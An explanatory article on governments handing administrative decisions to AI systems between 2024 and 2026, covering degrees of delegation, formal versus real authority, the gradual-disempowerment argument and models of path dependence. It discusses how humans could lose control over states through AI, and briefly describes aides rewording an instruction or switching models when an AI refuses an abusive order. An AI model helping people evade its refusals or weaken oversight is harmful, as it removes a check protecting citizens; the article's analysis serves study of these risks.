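# Government delegation of administrative decisions to AI systems, 2024 to 2026

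## What does it mean for a government to hand a decision to an AI system?

A government delegates a decision to an AI system when it lets the system do part or all of the judging on which the decision rests, such as who receives a benefit, which company keeps its contract or whether a rule stays in force. Schneier and Sanders (2025) note in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that many public programmes ran on a mix of people and machines long before the current wave of AI. Between 2024 and 2026, some governments also brought in language models, AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and answer written instructions, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Officials used AI to pick contracts and grants for cancellation, sort regulations for repeal, prepare purchases and help settle individual claims. Some researchers expect states to find such delegation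 hard to reverse.

### The parts of a decision

An administrative decision is a decision that a public body makes under legal powers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which binds most Canadian federal departments, applies the term to any such decision that affects "legal rights, privileges or interests". The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives examples such as assessing a permit application, admitting someone to the country, authorising a medicine for sale, and opening an investigation into a person's conduct.

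Some scholars define a decision more narrowly. *Automated decision-making and good administration* (Roehl, 2023) counts only binding rulings on a specific case and a specific person or firm, which American lawyers call adjudications or orders. This definition excludes the repeal of a regulation, because regulations apply generally. The wider definition is more useful because repealing a regulation is still an exercise of legal power by a public body, and governments have begun to use AI for it.

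Most administrative decisions involve gathering the facts, applying the legal criteria to them, choosing an outcome, giving reasons and hearing any appeal. A government can hand over any of these tasks to an AI system and keep the rest. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), a guide from Australia's federal complaints watchdog, lists systems that collect facts by matching data from other sources, that summarise a case or assess it provisionally, that recommend an outcome, and that decide.

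Some parts of a decision are easier to hand to a machine than others. The New South Wales Ombudsman's *The new machinery of government* (2021) illustrates this with a simple payment scheme. An applicant must be above a certain age and live in a certain area, and the official must also consider how much the applicant needs the money. A machine can easily check age and address because they have right answers, but assessing need takes judgement. A machine can produce a score for need, but the official must still consider that score and decide how much weight to give it. Canada's directive draws a similar boundary. It covers a system that scores applicants or sorts them by complexity, even if an officer makes the final decision, but not software that enforces an age limit of 18 written into a regulation.

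### Five degrees and 10,000 files

How much of a decision a government hands over depends on what the official still does. Roehl describes a scale from software that presents data, through software that suggests a decision, to software that decides with no public servant involved. A slightly finer scale has five levels: the system drafts, screens, recommends, decides unless an official objects, or decides alone.

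A hypothetical office manages 10,000 grants and has orders to end those that no longer fit a new policy. Reading one file properly takes twenty minutes.

In *drafting*, the official reads each file and makes the decision, and the system writes the letter. She sees all 10,000 files, which takes her 3,333 hours, or roughly two years of full-time work. The boundary becomes unclear if the system also summarises each file and she reads the summary instead, because her facts then come from the system. The Canadian guide accordingly treats a summary that helps an officer determine eligibility as partial automation of the decision.

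*Screening* is the obvious choice for an office that doesn't have two years. The system checks all 10,000 files and flags 500 as likely misfits. The official reads and decides only those 500, which takes 167 hours, or about a month. The system decides the other 9,500 cases, because nobody will open those files.

Suppose that someone who read every file carefully would have ended 400 grants, and that the system's 500 flagged grants include 300 of these. The official ends the 300 and keeps the 200 that the system flagged wrongly. She doesn't know about the other 100, which the system didn't flag. She could look for them by reading a sample of 300 unflagged files, but this would take another 100 hours and she would find only about three.

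When no official reads a file, the default outcome determines who bears any mistake. In this office, a missed file means that a grant continues when it should have stopped, and its holder is unlikely to complain. If the system instead flagged 500 grants worth renewing and the rest lapsed, 9,500 holders would lose their money without an official having read their files. Road cameras in New South Wales use a default that favours drivers. The NSW Ombudsman reports that since March 2020 a machine-learning system has sorted images of drivers, dropping those that appear to show no illegal phone use and passing the rest to an authorised officer, who checks them before any fine is issued. Guilty drivers whom the system misses are therefore not fined. The scheme had led to more than 260,000 penalties by November 2021.

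In *recommending*, the AI system attaches a proposal, "keep" or "end", to every file with a sentence of reasons, and the official approves or changes each one. Formally, she decides all 10,000 cases, but if she has the same month, she has one minute for each. She will catch an obviously absurd proposal but probably miss one that rests on a misread budget table. The five degrees therefore don't correspond neatly to how much a person sees. She sees twenty times as many files in recommending as in screening, but learns far less about each.

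Under the fourth degree, *deciding unless an official objects*, the system doesn't need approval to act. It sends out 500 termination notices that take effect after fourteen days, and the official opens perhaps 40 files, intervening where she notices a possible problem or a grant holder protests. Under *deciding alone*, the notices take effect at once, and a person reads a file only if the grant holder appeals. Even then, a person may not read it if software sorts the appeals.

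Governments have long used automated systems that decide cases alone. Roehl cites research from 2002 on fully automated handling of minor traffic offences and student grants in the Netherlands. The NSW Ombudsman describes a 2018 Western Australian case in which a court's case management system had dismissed a man's debt claim without human intervention because he had taken no step for a set period. By then it was too late for him to bring a new claim. The state's Supreme Court set the dismissal aside on the narrow ground that the rules allowed dismissal only of cases on an "Inactive Cases List", which the system did not keep.

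### The signature and the choice

In all but the last of these arrangements, the official keeps the right to decide, but how much control she has over the decision can vary. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions.

Their model has a superior and a subordinate who each try to learn which of several projects is best. The superior finds out with probability E, the subordinate with probability e. If she is informed, she picks her own favourite, which is worth B to her. If she is not and he is, she accepts his proposal, because choosing blindly could turn out worse. In a simple version of the model, α is the chance that his favourite is also hers and the other option is worth nothing to her. Her expected payoff is then

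E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself. The middle term covers the cases in which she rubber-stamps, and there the subordinate has real authority.

The grant office fits this fairly well. Suppose the official signs 10,000 recommendations but properly investigates only 500 of them, so that E is 0.05. The system always has a proposal (e = 1), and nine times in ten it is the one she would have chosen with full knowledge (α = 0.9). The system then has real authority over 95 per cent of the files. She has a good reason to investigate so few, since she still gets 90.5 per cent of what perfect knowledge would give her, before subtracting her own effort.

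As the system becomes more reliable, she has less reason to check, so real authority moves towards the system while formal authority stays where it was. In the model, she keeps checking until a little more checking is no longer worth the effort. The gain from that extra checking is (1 − α·e)·B, which is a tenth of B when α is 0.9 and a hundredth when α is 0.99. Aghion and Tirole find that overload and urgency also increase the subordinate's real authority, and both are common in government offices.

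They also model something close to the fourth degree, which they call "contingent delegation". The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the superior can stop him afterwards. She does so only when the loss from letting his choice stand exceeds the burden of stopping him, so she knowingly leaves some mistakes uncorrected. For example, if reinstating a grant takes days of paperwork, the office may let a small wrongful termination stand.

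The analogy is limited because software doesn't need an incentive to work. Aghion and Tirole's subordinate has his own interests and works harder when his boss is less likely to overrule him, and much of their paper concerns the trade-off between that effort and the boss's control. Their argument about information still applies, because whoever knows the files controls most of what happens to them, whether or not the law would accept the official's signature as a decision.

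Control over which options reach an official can matter more than the power to sign off on them. An official who reviews 500 flagged files can clear any of them, but she cannot act on a file the system did not flag. In *Behavioural feasible set*, Park (2026) applies Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority to commercial AI, and argues that a system that proposes the options can acquire real authority even where managers keep formal sign-off.

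Some of that authority lies with the people who set up the software. They wrote the instruction that told the system what counts as a misfit, and they decided whether it should err towards flagging too many files or too few. The NSW Ombudsman regards these choices as public policy and worries that they fall to technicians or outside suppliers, who may not have to tell the agency that there was a choice to make. Park adds that the vendor has already shaped the model's leanings before any office writes an instruction, which he calls "stacked delegation". He tested versions of Meta's Llama model on 20 two-way choices, before and after the vendor trained it to fit values such as safety and honesty, a process called alignment. After alignment, the model was substantially less able to change its recommendation when the context gave it legitimate reason to, and leading commercial models were at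 least comparably rigid. His scenarios concern management decisions, so we can only guess how strong the effect is in grant files or benefit claims.

### From built systems to general models

None of this depends on language models. What they changed is how easily an office can start.

The older systems came in two broad kinds. In a rule-based system, programmers write the rules themselves, such as paying a set benefit to applicants who earn below a certain amount. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, give the benefits platforms of Florida, Texas and California as examples, and trace their failures mostly to incorrectly coded rules. A statistical system derives its rules from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for instance, uses historical child welfare records to score a family's risk of child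 abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. Its method, logistic regression, is simple enough that an auditor can see which facts raise a score. Other statistical systems, such as deep neural networks, are hard even for experts to inspect in this way.

The agency had to have the system built. The NSW Ombudsman, setting aside general AI as speculative, wrote in 2021 that machine technology "must first be designed and built" for its task. Building a statistical tool meant collecting and labelling past cases, deciding what the tool should predict, and tuning and testing it. Agencies without the skills to do this hired contractors.

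A language model is already trained when an agency starts using it. Rystrøm and colleagues class it as a general-purpose system that users can adapt to many tasks through plain-language instructions, and observe that an agency can fit it into its procedures without specialised AI engineers. As these models spread through offices from 2023 onwards, an agency that already paid for access to one could try it on new files without a separate procurement. An employee could describe in a paragraph which grants to flag and have a list within days.

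The slower design stage gave lawyers and policy staff a chance to check whether the system matched the statute, which is why the NSW Ombudsman wanted them on the design team from the start. When an agency types a paragraph into a general model instead, there is no such chance unless the agency creates one. Agencies may also test too little. Rystrøm and colleagues cite New York City's MyCity chatbot, which ran on outside models and was released to business owners without enough testing on local law. Among other things, it told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips.

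Language models can also be applied to parts of a decision that programmers could not easily code. Statutes often require officials to decide whether someone is a "fit and proper person" or whether a step serves the "public interest", and the Commonwealth Ombudsman lists both phrases as signs that the law gives an official discretion. A language model will answer either question as readily as it checks a date of birth, and will give reasons. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that a model's explanation may not reflect the basis of its output, and that fluent prose can make the explanation seem more authoritative than it is. Someone who appeals against a termination letter could end up contesting reasons that had nothing to do with the decision.

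*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the US federal government's inventory listed 3,611 uses of AI by 2025, 445 of them "high-impact". The totals don't show how many of these uses involve an administrative decision, or to what degree. Caputo, who is more hopeful than most about where this could lead, argues that earlier technologies gave the state more complexity than its few experts could work through, but that general-purpose AI might let courts, legislators and the public examine large records at much lower cost. In the grant office, that could mean running a second model over the 9,500 files nobody opened and having an official read the ones on which the two models disagree.

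## Why is delegation by states predicted to be hard to reverse?

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest argument for expecting governments to have trouble reversing delegation to AI systems, even when they are formally free to stop using them. Its hypothesis is that people gradually lose influence over economies, cultures and states as AI replaces human participation, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. The paper circulated from January 2025, and a leading machine-learning conference published it that July as a position paper, a format for arguing a case.

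The argument that delegation by states will be hard to reverse starts from the claim that states treat people well partly because they need them. AI can remove that need, and states have strong incentives to let it do so. Once that has happened, people no longer have the leverage to restore the old arrangement.

### Why states need people

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit human control over a state, such as voting, from implicit control, which comes from the state's dependence on people. States need people to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff government offices. A ruler who treats people badly enough runs short of money, soldiers or administrators, even if those people can't vote.

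For administrative decisions, the most important check is the staff who carry them out. Suppose a minister tells the grant office to end grants in towns that voted for the opposition. An official can object, work slowly, call a journalist or resign, and in an office of fifty the minister has to expect that somebody will. A language model might refuse too, but the minister's aides could reword the instruction or try a different model, and nobody else would hear about it.

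David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, defended the premise in a January 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. He argued that people's control over their governments is already weak, and that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom, private property and self-determination were the best way to achieve growth.

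The evidence for this prediction is historical and fairly thin. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live off oil or similar income and so have less reason to respond to taxpayers. Norway doesn't fit this pattern well, since it grew rich on oil and stayed democratic. A defender of the argument can answer that Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and that it still needs Norwegians to run its ministries and guard its borders, so oil only partly reduced its dependence on them. Pensions are also hard to square with the argument, since rich democracies spend heavily on people who have stopped working and will never fight, presumably in part because those people vote. Voting can apparently protect people whom the state doesn't otherwise need, at least while most other voters still work.

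Every government still needed its people in 2026, and states still relied largely on taxes from people's work and spending. The loss of that need therefore can't explain why governments delegated decisions to AI between 2024 and 2026. Those years provide some evidence about the incentives to delegate and how hard delegation is to reverse, but not about whether states neglect people they no longer need.

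### Three incentives

Kulveit and colleagues name three incentives that push states towards AI: competition between states, administrative efficiency and enhanced control.

According to the competition argument, a state that keeps slow human procedures falls behind its rivals in wealth and military power. Duvenaud expects states that let people participate meaningfully to be at a disadvantage. He also expects that putting a person in charge of anything important will come to look irresponsible, like letting a visiting child perform surgery. The argument is persuasive for missile defence but much less so for grants, because a country will not lose a war by reviewing grant files slowly.

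A state may delegate decisions to save time, even without a foreign rival, and then find the change hard to reverse. The hypothetical grant office adopted screening for this reason. If the finance ministry sees that the office needed only a month of reading and sets next year's budget accordingly, the office can no longer afford to read every file, even if it would like to.

Enhanced control means AI helps a government watch its population and influence what people do. AI could also give ministers more control over their own departments by replacing officials who might leak documents or resign in protest.

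If AI systems follow instructions, power may end up concentrated in the few people who give the instructions, instead of slipping away from everyone. Some sceptics of gradual disempowerment think this is the likelier danger. Duvenaud partly agrees. He expects people's connections to the state to weaken for a while, and then some faster loss of control, such as a coup. The distinction matters for reversibility because, if power has become concentrated, someone can still reverse the delegation but has a strong reason not to.

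### What the drift would look like

Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue and parliaments to keep passing laws, but with politicians relying on AI systems to tell them what the law is and what it should be. The bureaucracy would become too opaque for people to follow, and reviewing its work would also require AI.

These signs are hard to tell apart from ordinary modernisation. Ministers have always asked lawyers what the law is, and few citizens could ever follow the tax code. Using a second model to check the grant office's unopened files looks like a sensible safeguard, but it would also count as review that needs AI. Whether that is worrying depends on whether officials could still check the files without the second model.

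Kulveit and colleagues name such political indicators but don't measure them. They set no threshold at which reliance on AI becomes disempowerment, and they give no timetable for government offices. Their conclusion, an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence" over the systems people depend on, concerns whole societies and rests largely on feedback between those systems. Economic power shapes political decisions and culture, and cultural change alters how people vote and spend. People who had lost economic power would therefore have less to bargain with when they tried to recover political influence.

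The general argument does not predict whether a single office can reverse its delegation. An office could find its own system impossible to remove while the country remained thoroughly democratic, or it could drop the system next year without disproving anything about the next fifty years. A prediction about offices needs a more local mechanism, and the obvious candidate is path dependence, in which an early choice becomes easier to continue and harder to abandon over time. A delegation ratchet is a stronger version of this, in which each handover of decisions also makes further handovers more likely.

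The word "ratchet" comes from *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which describes an "institutional ratchet" in state and county systems. Routine politics pushes these systems in one direction, though whether a system moves depends on how it is set up. The changes affect a system's purpose, how people can appeal and how far officials have codified its rules. Reversing them takes pressure from outside routine politics, and even then the system doesn't return to its starting point.

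*Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* attributes the ratchet to how governments arrange their systems rather than to welfare AI in general. This claim is narrower than the one in Kulveit and colleagues' paper, and easier to test because it comes with conditions. In the established systems, human oversight and who bears the burden of errors both stayed stable, which slowed the drift. If that is right, reversing delegation could be much harder for one office than for another with the same software. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) presents a formal model in which reliance on AI and loss of skill reinforce each other.

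### Delegation that works too well

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, reach a similar prediction. They treat AI in government as delegation from a principal to an agent, like that between Aghion and Tirole's superior and subordinate. The standard theory assumes that the principal sets the terms, but Wuttke and colleagues doubt that this holds for AI, because suppliers and standardised products limit what a government can demand. A government that has replaced its experts with a system may also be unable to take the work back.

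Wuttke and colleagues group the problems with delegation into three kinds. *Assessability* is whether anyone can understand how the system reaches its decisions, *dependency* is whether the government can reverse the delegation, and *contestability* is whether people can challenge the results. All three can get worse while the system performs well. Because the system saves money, the government uses it more widely and keeps fewer people who know the work, and the loss of control becomes apparent only later. They call this "failure by success". On this account, a good system may be harder to abandon than a mediocre one, because an office that gets bad results in the first month will probably drop the software while its staff still remember how to do the job.

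They then ran an experiment on how the public would react. They recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through Prolific, an online survey panel, and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three descriptions of how a government might handle tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions. For each topic, the person saw one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, officials did the work, with the usual delays and mistakes. In another, an AI system did it faster and more cheaply. The other three described the same advantages of the AI system, and each added a paragraph on dependency, contestability or assessability.

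The favourable description of AI raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71 points. It also raised people's sense that they were losing control over government decisions, by 0.36 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

The warnings had much larger effects. The sense of lost control averaged 4.14 among people who read about human officials and 5.43 among those who read about dependency, a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. The averages for assessability and contestability were 5.43 and 5.36. The share of people above the middle of the scale rose from 45.4 per cent with human officials to 81.6 per cent with the dependency warning. All three warnings also pushed trust below its level for human officials, and depending on the warning, between 65.6 and 70.5 per cent of readers wanted the state to use less AI. After the purely favourable description, 23 per cent still wanted more AI,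 against 45.4 per cent after the description of human officials. (The paper prints 45.4 per cent for both of these baselines, so one of them may be a slip.)

The effects are large partly because the warnings are blunt. In the tax example, people who saw the dependency paragraph read that the authority had laid off many of its auditors, that nobody left had the expertise to trace errors in returns from self-employed people, and that a return to human checks "would hardly be possible". The experiment therefore measures how people react to being told that the state has become dependent on AI. It doesn't show that any state has, though Wuttke and colleagues suggest that policy research might trace that kind of dependency. The paragraph also combines layoffs, errors and expert alarm, so we can't tell which of these moved people. We also can't tell how much of the reaction was specific to AI, because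 nobody read a similarly grim paragraph about human officials.

### Would people put up with it?

If most people want less AI once they hear about dependency, they may stop the process before it is complete. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises this objection to Kulveit and colleagues and to a similar scenario by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. Jedlička argues that these scenarios include only positive feedback, in which each change strengthens the next, and omit negative feedback, such as protest or regulation, that would slow the process. Jedlička also objects that they portray the public as passive and assume that AI spreads in much the same way everywhere.

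His examples of resistance include the Luddites, textile workers who broke machines in England in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers, whose union won attention for its demands on AI during its 2023 strike. He adds that workers threatened by AI are often highly skilled and may organise better than earlier generations did. But he concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, and his cases mostly concern jobs. People who lose their jobs to a machine usually know it, but someone whose grant application is among the 9,500 files that nobody opened may never find out, and so would have no reason to protest. Negative feedback is therefore probably weaker in administration than in the labour market, unless the law requires the office to disclose how it decides or a journalist reveals it.

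Duvenaud's interview predates Jedlička's critique but partly answers it. He doesn't expect the public to be passive, and thinks many people without work would become something like full-time activists, because persuading the government to pay them more would be their only way to get ahead. This would make politics unstable and give governments another reason to keep citizens out of power, so resistance could speed up the process it was meant to stop. Jedlička concedes that a government may be stronger after suppressing an uprising.

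His objection about uneven spread is stronger. The European Union, China and the United States have different laws and institutions, and he expects AI to follow different paths in each. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that competition will force slower states to follow. That may be true of weapons and perhaps of economic policy, but it is hard to see why Denmark would have to automate its welfare decisions because Texas did. For ordinary offices, it seems defensible to claim only that delegation becomes hard to reverse under certain conditions, not that it does so everywhere.

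Jedlička's view of lock-in is closer to the one he criticises than the tone of his critique suggests. He accepts that sunk costs, routines and the need to coordinate can make early choices hard to undo. One of his examples is railway gauges. The United States had more than twenty incompatible gauges before the Civil War, and the Union's victory helped make one of them the standard. He also imagines a bloc of "AI-loyalists", people whose livelihoods depend on AI and who defend its expansion, which is the same kind of positive feedback he criticises others for relying on. He grants that events could follow the gradual scenario for an extended period before sudden unrest interrupted it. Over a few years of decisions in government offices, the two accounts could therefore look much the same.

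### The off switch

A simpler reply is that elected governments can switch software off. A minister can cancel the licence, and voters who dislike the system can replace the minister. The argument about offices does not assume that software would resist being switched off. This reply is correct as far as formal authority goes, and it rules out the more dramatic ways delegation might become permanent.

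Switching off the grant office's system takes minutes, but people must then spend 3,333 hours reading the 10,000 files. If the office has kept its readers, it can return to the old procedure at the old price. If it has let them go, it must hire and train new ones, abandon the review or turn the system back on. The reversal cost is the time, money and legal or political force that a government needs to return a decision to people, and it depends heavily on what the office did with its savings. Wuttke and colleagues' worry about dependency amounts to a prediction that this cost will rise.

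Somebody also has to want to reverse the delegation. Better AI might help by warning citizens and politicians that they were losing control and suggesting what to do. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope, but gives two reasons it might not be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate against it, as they did before the First World War. Governments might also keep fully obedient systems for themselves and allow everyone else only restricted versions that won't help organise opposition. He says it is unclear whether the better advice would outweigh the stronger competitive pressure.

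The problem of coordinating with other countries applies less to civilian agencies than to armies. A welfare ministry can return to human decisions even if other countries do not. However, the government must support the change, and an election may bring in a government with other plans.

*AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) models what a new government can do with an approval process it inherits. Suppose the process checks each proposed measure against written rules and either passes or flags it. A government that wants to weaken legal protections can submit a measure, see the result, adjust the wording and try again. If each attempt had an independent 2 per cent chance of passing, the chance of at least one success would be 18 per cent after ten attempts and 87 per cent after a hundred. The government can improve on these odds because it can learn from each result something about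 which measures will pass.

In the model, the chance of finding such a measure never falls as the process handles more decisions or as its rules become more codified, and never rises as safeguards become stronger. Codification also has a benefit, because written rules, tests and records make departures from the law easier to detect, challenge and reverse. The model doesn't show that any government has behaved this way, but it weakens the assumption that an election will correct bad delegation, because the winner may find the inherited system useful and keep it. If the previous government left strong enough safeguards, opponents are likely to challenge the new government before it finds a measure that passes.

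## What would show a ratchet at work, and not ordinary adoption?

Suppose the hypothetical grant office screens 10,000 files with AI this year and 20,000 next year. A ratchet would produce that growth, but so would a good product. To tell them apart, we need to define path dependence more precisely than "early choices matter" and decide in advance what evidence would count against a ratchet.

### Increasing returns

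Pierson (2000) complained in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* that political scientists used "path dependence" for two ideas. In the broad sense, earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. In the narrow sense, which he adopted, each step in one direction makes another more likely, because switching to an alternative gets harder along the way. Economists call this increasing returns.

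His illustration is an urn that holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. On the first draw the odds are even. If the ball is red, the chance of red on the next draw is two in three, and after three reds in a row it is four in five. The mix of colours eventually settles, but nobody can know beforehand where, and early draws affect it far more than late ones. If delegation works like this, an accident such as which of two offices got its software first could still shape how they work ten years later.

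Pierson takes four sources of increasing returns from the economist W. Brian Arthur. High set-up costs give people a reason to stay with what they have paid for. Users get better with practice. Some options, such as telephones, become more valuable as more people adopt them. People also back the option they expect to win, which makes it more likely to win.

High set-up costs matter less for the grant office than they would have ten years ago. The office has spent little on its general language model and could move its paragraph of instructions to a competitor's model in an afternoon, unless it has paid to connect the model to its records. The other three sources are easier to find: staff learn how to phrase instructions, applicants start to write in a form that software reads easily, and trainees who expect software to take over the reading have little reason to become good at it.

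Pierson argues that increasing returns are especially common in politics, and often harder to reverse there than in markets. A firm that keeps a bad system may lose customers to competitors, but a grant office has none. Politicians also gain little by paying now for something that helps after the next election. When an adviser raised the long-term finances of the US pension system in 1981, the budget director David Stockman replied that he wouldn't waste political capital on "some other guy's problem" in 2010. Rehiring file readers presents a similar problem, because the minister who orders it has to fund the wages, while a successor gets an office that can manage without the software.

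Unlike markets, governments can order everyone to switch at once. Pierson's example is Britain's adoption of metric units, where switching cost little and the main difficulty was getting people to switch together. He doubts that governments will often manage this when switching is expensive.

Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, objected that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. Constraints can also cause it. If the grant office has a fixed budget, money it spends on software can't go to readers, so the first purchase can crowd out the alternative even if the software never becomes more useful. Page also points out that in Pierson's urn only the number of red and black draws matters, not their order. In an office the order probably matters a lot. An office can still back out if it tests the software for a year before letting its readers go, but it may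 not be able to if it lets them go first.

Page's most useful distinction for judging governments is between history shaping the route to an outcome and history shaping the outcome itself. In the westward expansion of the United States, the order in which farmers, trappers and gold-seekers moved decided which regions filled up first, but people would eventually have moved from Ohio to California even without the gold. AI in government may be similar. If accidents decide only which ministry adopts it first, and every ministry ends up with it because it is cheap and works, there is no ratchet.

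### A model of skill and reliance

Huang and Vishnoi model one possible ratchet mathematically. A learner faces a long series of similar tasks and delegates a share of them, *p*, to an AI system. The learner's skill, *s*, runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means flawless work, and the AI's skill, *a*, is fixed. The loss on each task is the squared distance from perfection, which is (1 − s)² when the learner does the task and (1 − a)² when the AI does.

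Skill changes at the rate

ds/dt = s(1 − s) · [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D·p·s]

and delegation changes at the rate

dp/dt = k·p(1 − p) · [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

In the skill equation, (1 − p)(1 − s) is learning through practice. It is large when the learner does most of the tasks and still has much to learn. The term D·p·s is forgetting, where D is the rate of decay. Forgetting grows with the share of tasks delegated and the skill there is to lose. The delegation equation compares the two losses. Delegation rises while the AI does better work than the learner and falls once the learner does better. The constant k sets how quickly the learner reacts. The factors s(1 − s) and p(1 − p) keep both quantities between 0 and 1.

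When delegation can respond to results in this way, the model has two stable end states. In one, the learner has full skill and delegates nothing (s = 1, p = 0). In the other, the learner has no skill and delegates everything (s = 0, p = 1). Between them lies a saddle, a point of balance like the top of a mountain pass, at

s = a, p = (1 − a) / (1 − (1 − D)a)

A dividing line runs through the saddle. Learners who start above it, with more delegation, end up delegating everything, while those who start below it reach full skill. The line is higher for more skilled learners, so they can delegate more than beginners and still recover.

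The model describes a single learner, so applying it to the grant office is only an illustration, with *s* standing for the staff's combined skill at judging files. In this example, D = 2, the default in Huang and Vishnoi's plots, and the office has a skill of 0.5 and delegates 20 per cent of its files.

If the AI's skill is also 0.5, the saddle lies at (0.5, 1/3). The office delegates less than a third of its files, so it is below the line. Its practice term is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and its forgetting term is 2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2, so skill grows. Once the staff do better than the AI, they delegate less, get more practice and improve further, until they reach full skill.

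If the AI's skill is 0.8, the saddle lies at (0.8, 0.11). Because the dividing line rises with skill, an office with a skill of 0.5 can delegate at most 11 per cent of its files and still recover. This office delegates 20 per cent, so it slides into full delegation, although it started with the same staff and habits. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, better AI never raises the dividing line, so more starting points lead to lost skill.

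At first, testing the staff would not distinguish the two offices. Skill grows at the same initial rate in both because the AI's quality doesn't appear in the skill equation. With k = 3, again the default, the skill of the staff with the better AI rises from 0.50 to just over 0.52, and begins to fall only when the office delegates about 31 per cent of its files.

The slide happens only if delegation responds to results. If a rule held the office's delegation at exactly 20 per cent, its skill would settle at two-thirds, however good the AI was. Making delegation less convenient can also stop the slide. Huang and Vishnoi add a fixed penalty to each delegated task, which in an office might be a form justifying the handover. In the example, a penalty of 0.21 makes the AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5, since 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, and the office recovers.

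Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI will eventually perform worse with it than without it. The proof relies on the optimistic assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone becomes perfect. Real grant officers may level off at a skill of 0.7. An AI at 0.8 would then make better decisions than they ever could, and under full delegation the office would lose its independence without its decisions getting worse.

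The model contains no courts, elections or budgets, and Huang and Vishnoi say that it is stylised and not calibrated to real behaviour. It also represents a single learner, whereas an office can lose half its skill in a day by dismissing people, or regain it by hiring them back. The model therefore can't forecast what any ministry will do, but it shows how two similar offices could end up very different, and what someone would have to measure to find out whether they had.

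### Five tests

The reinforcement and reversal tests below check directly for the two defining features of a delegation ratchet. The scope, review and capacity tests check for more easily observed changes through which a ratchet would probably work.

| Test | What would confirm a ratchet | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope**: do the delegated tasks grow? | The office delegates new kinds of decision, or moves from drafting towards screening, recommending or deciding | The delegated tasks stay the same or shrink over several years |
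| **Review**: does human checking thin out? | Officials check less, although the system makes as many errors as before | Checking holds steady, or falls only as far as errors do |
| **Capacity**: do the people and skills to do the work by hand disappear? | Trained staff leave without replacement, or those who stay get worse at working without the system | The office could still clear its files by hand |
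| **Reversal**: does stopping cost more than starting? | Ending the delegation takes more time, money or legal force than beginning it did, and the gap widens with time | A manager ends it by ordinary means for about what it cost to begin |
| **Reinforcement**: does earlier delegation itself cause more? | Offices that delegated early by accident later delegate more than similar offices that did not | The two groups delegate equally once they face the same prices, orders and software |

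Growth in scope is the weakest evidence, because almost any explanation of AI adoption predicts it. It is also hard to establish without good records. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, assumes, but does not show, that organisations under productivity pressure "ratchet delegation upward". It also has each team keep a registry of what it has delegated, how much autonomy the AI has, why, and how well it has performed. Comparing two copies of such a registry, a year apart, would largely settle the scope test for one office. Contracts and press releases are less useful because they show only what an office bought or promised.

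Thinner review is ambiguous evidence because a sensible supervisor also checks reliable staff less often. If the system's error rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent and the official halves her time per file, she has probably adjusted well. If the error rate stays at 10 per cent, better performance doesn't explain the cut. The override rate alone won't distinguish these cases, because an official may never override the system either because it is excellent or because she isn't reading the files. The office could find out by planting 20 known mistakes among them. Catching 18 would show that she is reviewing the files, while catching only three would show that she is mostly signing them without checking.

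Staff numbers are only a partial measure of capacity, because people can keep their jobs and forget how to do the work. Huang and Vishnoi propose measuring skill with randomly chosen tasks that people do without AI. The choice has to be random because the tasks people prefer to do without AI may be unusually easy. The grant office could have its staff read fifty random files without AI every quarter, which would also keep them in practice. Park observes that standard theories of delegation assume an organisation can revise the limits of what it delegates. An office without skilled readers could revise those limits formally, but it would lack the skill to take the work back.

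The reversal test should count only the burdens that reversal adds. The 3,333 hours of reading by hand are mostly work the office already faced before it had any software. Reversal adds burdens such as recruitment, training, penalties for leaving a contract early, lawsuits and any backlog that builds up meanwhile. An office that has never tried to stop provides no direct evidence either way. A single reversal, even a dramatic one, doesn't disprove path dependence. Pierson expects change to continue within limits until something disrupts whatever keeps the path going, so the difficulty of the reversal matters more than the fact that it happened.

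Reinforcement is the hardest to establish. Heckman (1981) faced the same difficulty in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* when studying married women's employment. Women who have worked before are more likely to work later. Working may have changed them, for example by giving them skills, which Heckman calls true state dependence. But some women may have been more likely to work all along, which he calls spurious state dependence. Among women past their childbearing years, he found that past work mattered for current employment even after he controlled for such differences. Methods that controlled poorly for these differences "dramatically overstate" the effect.

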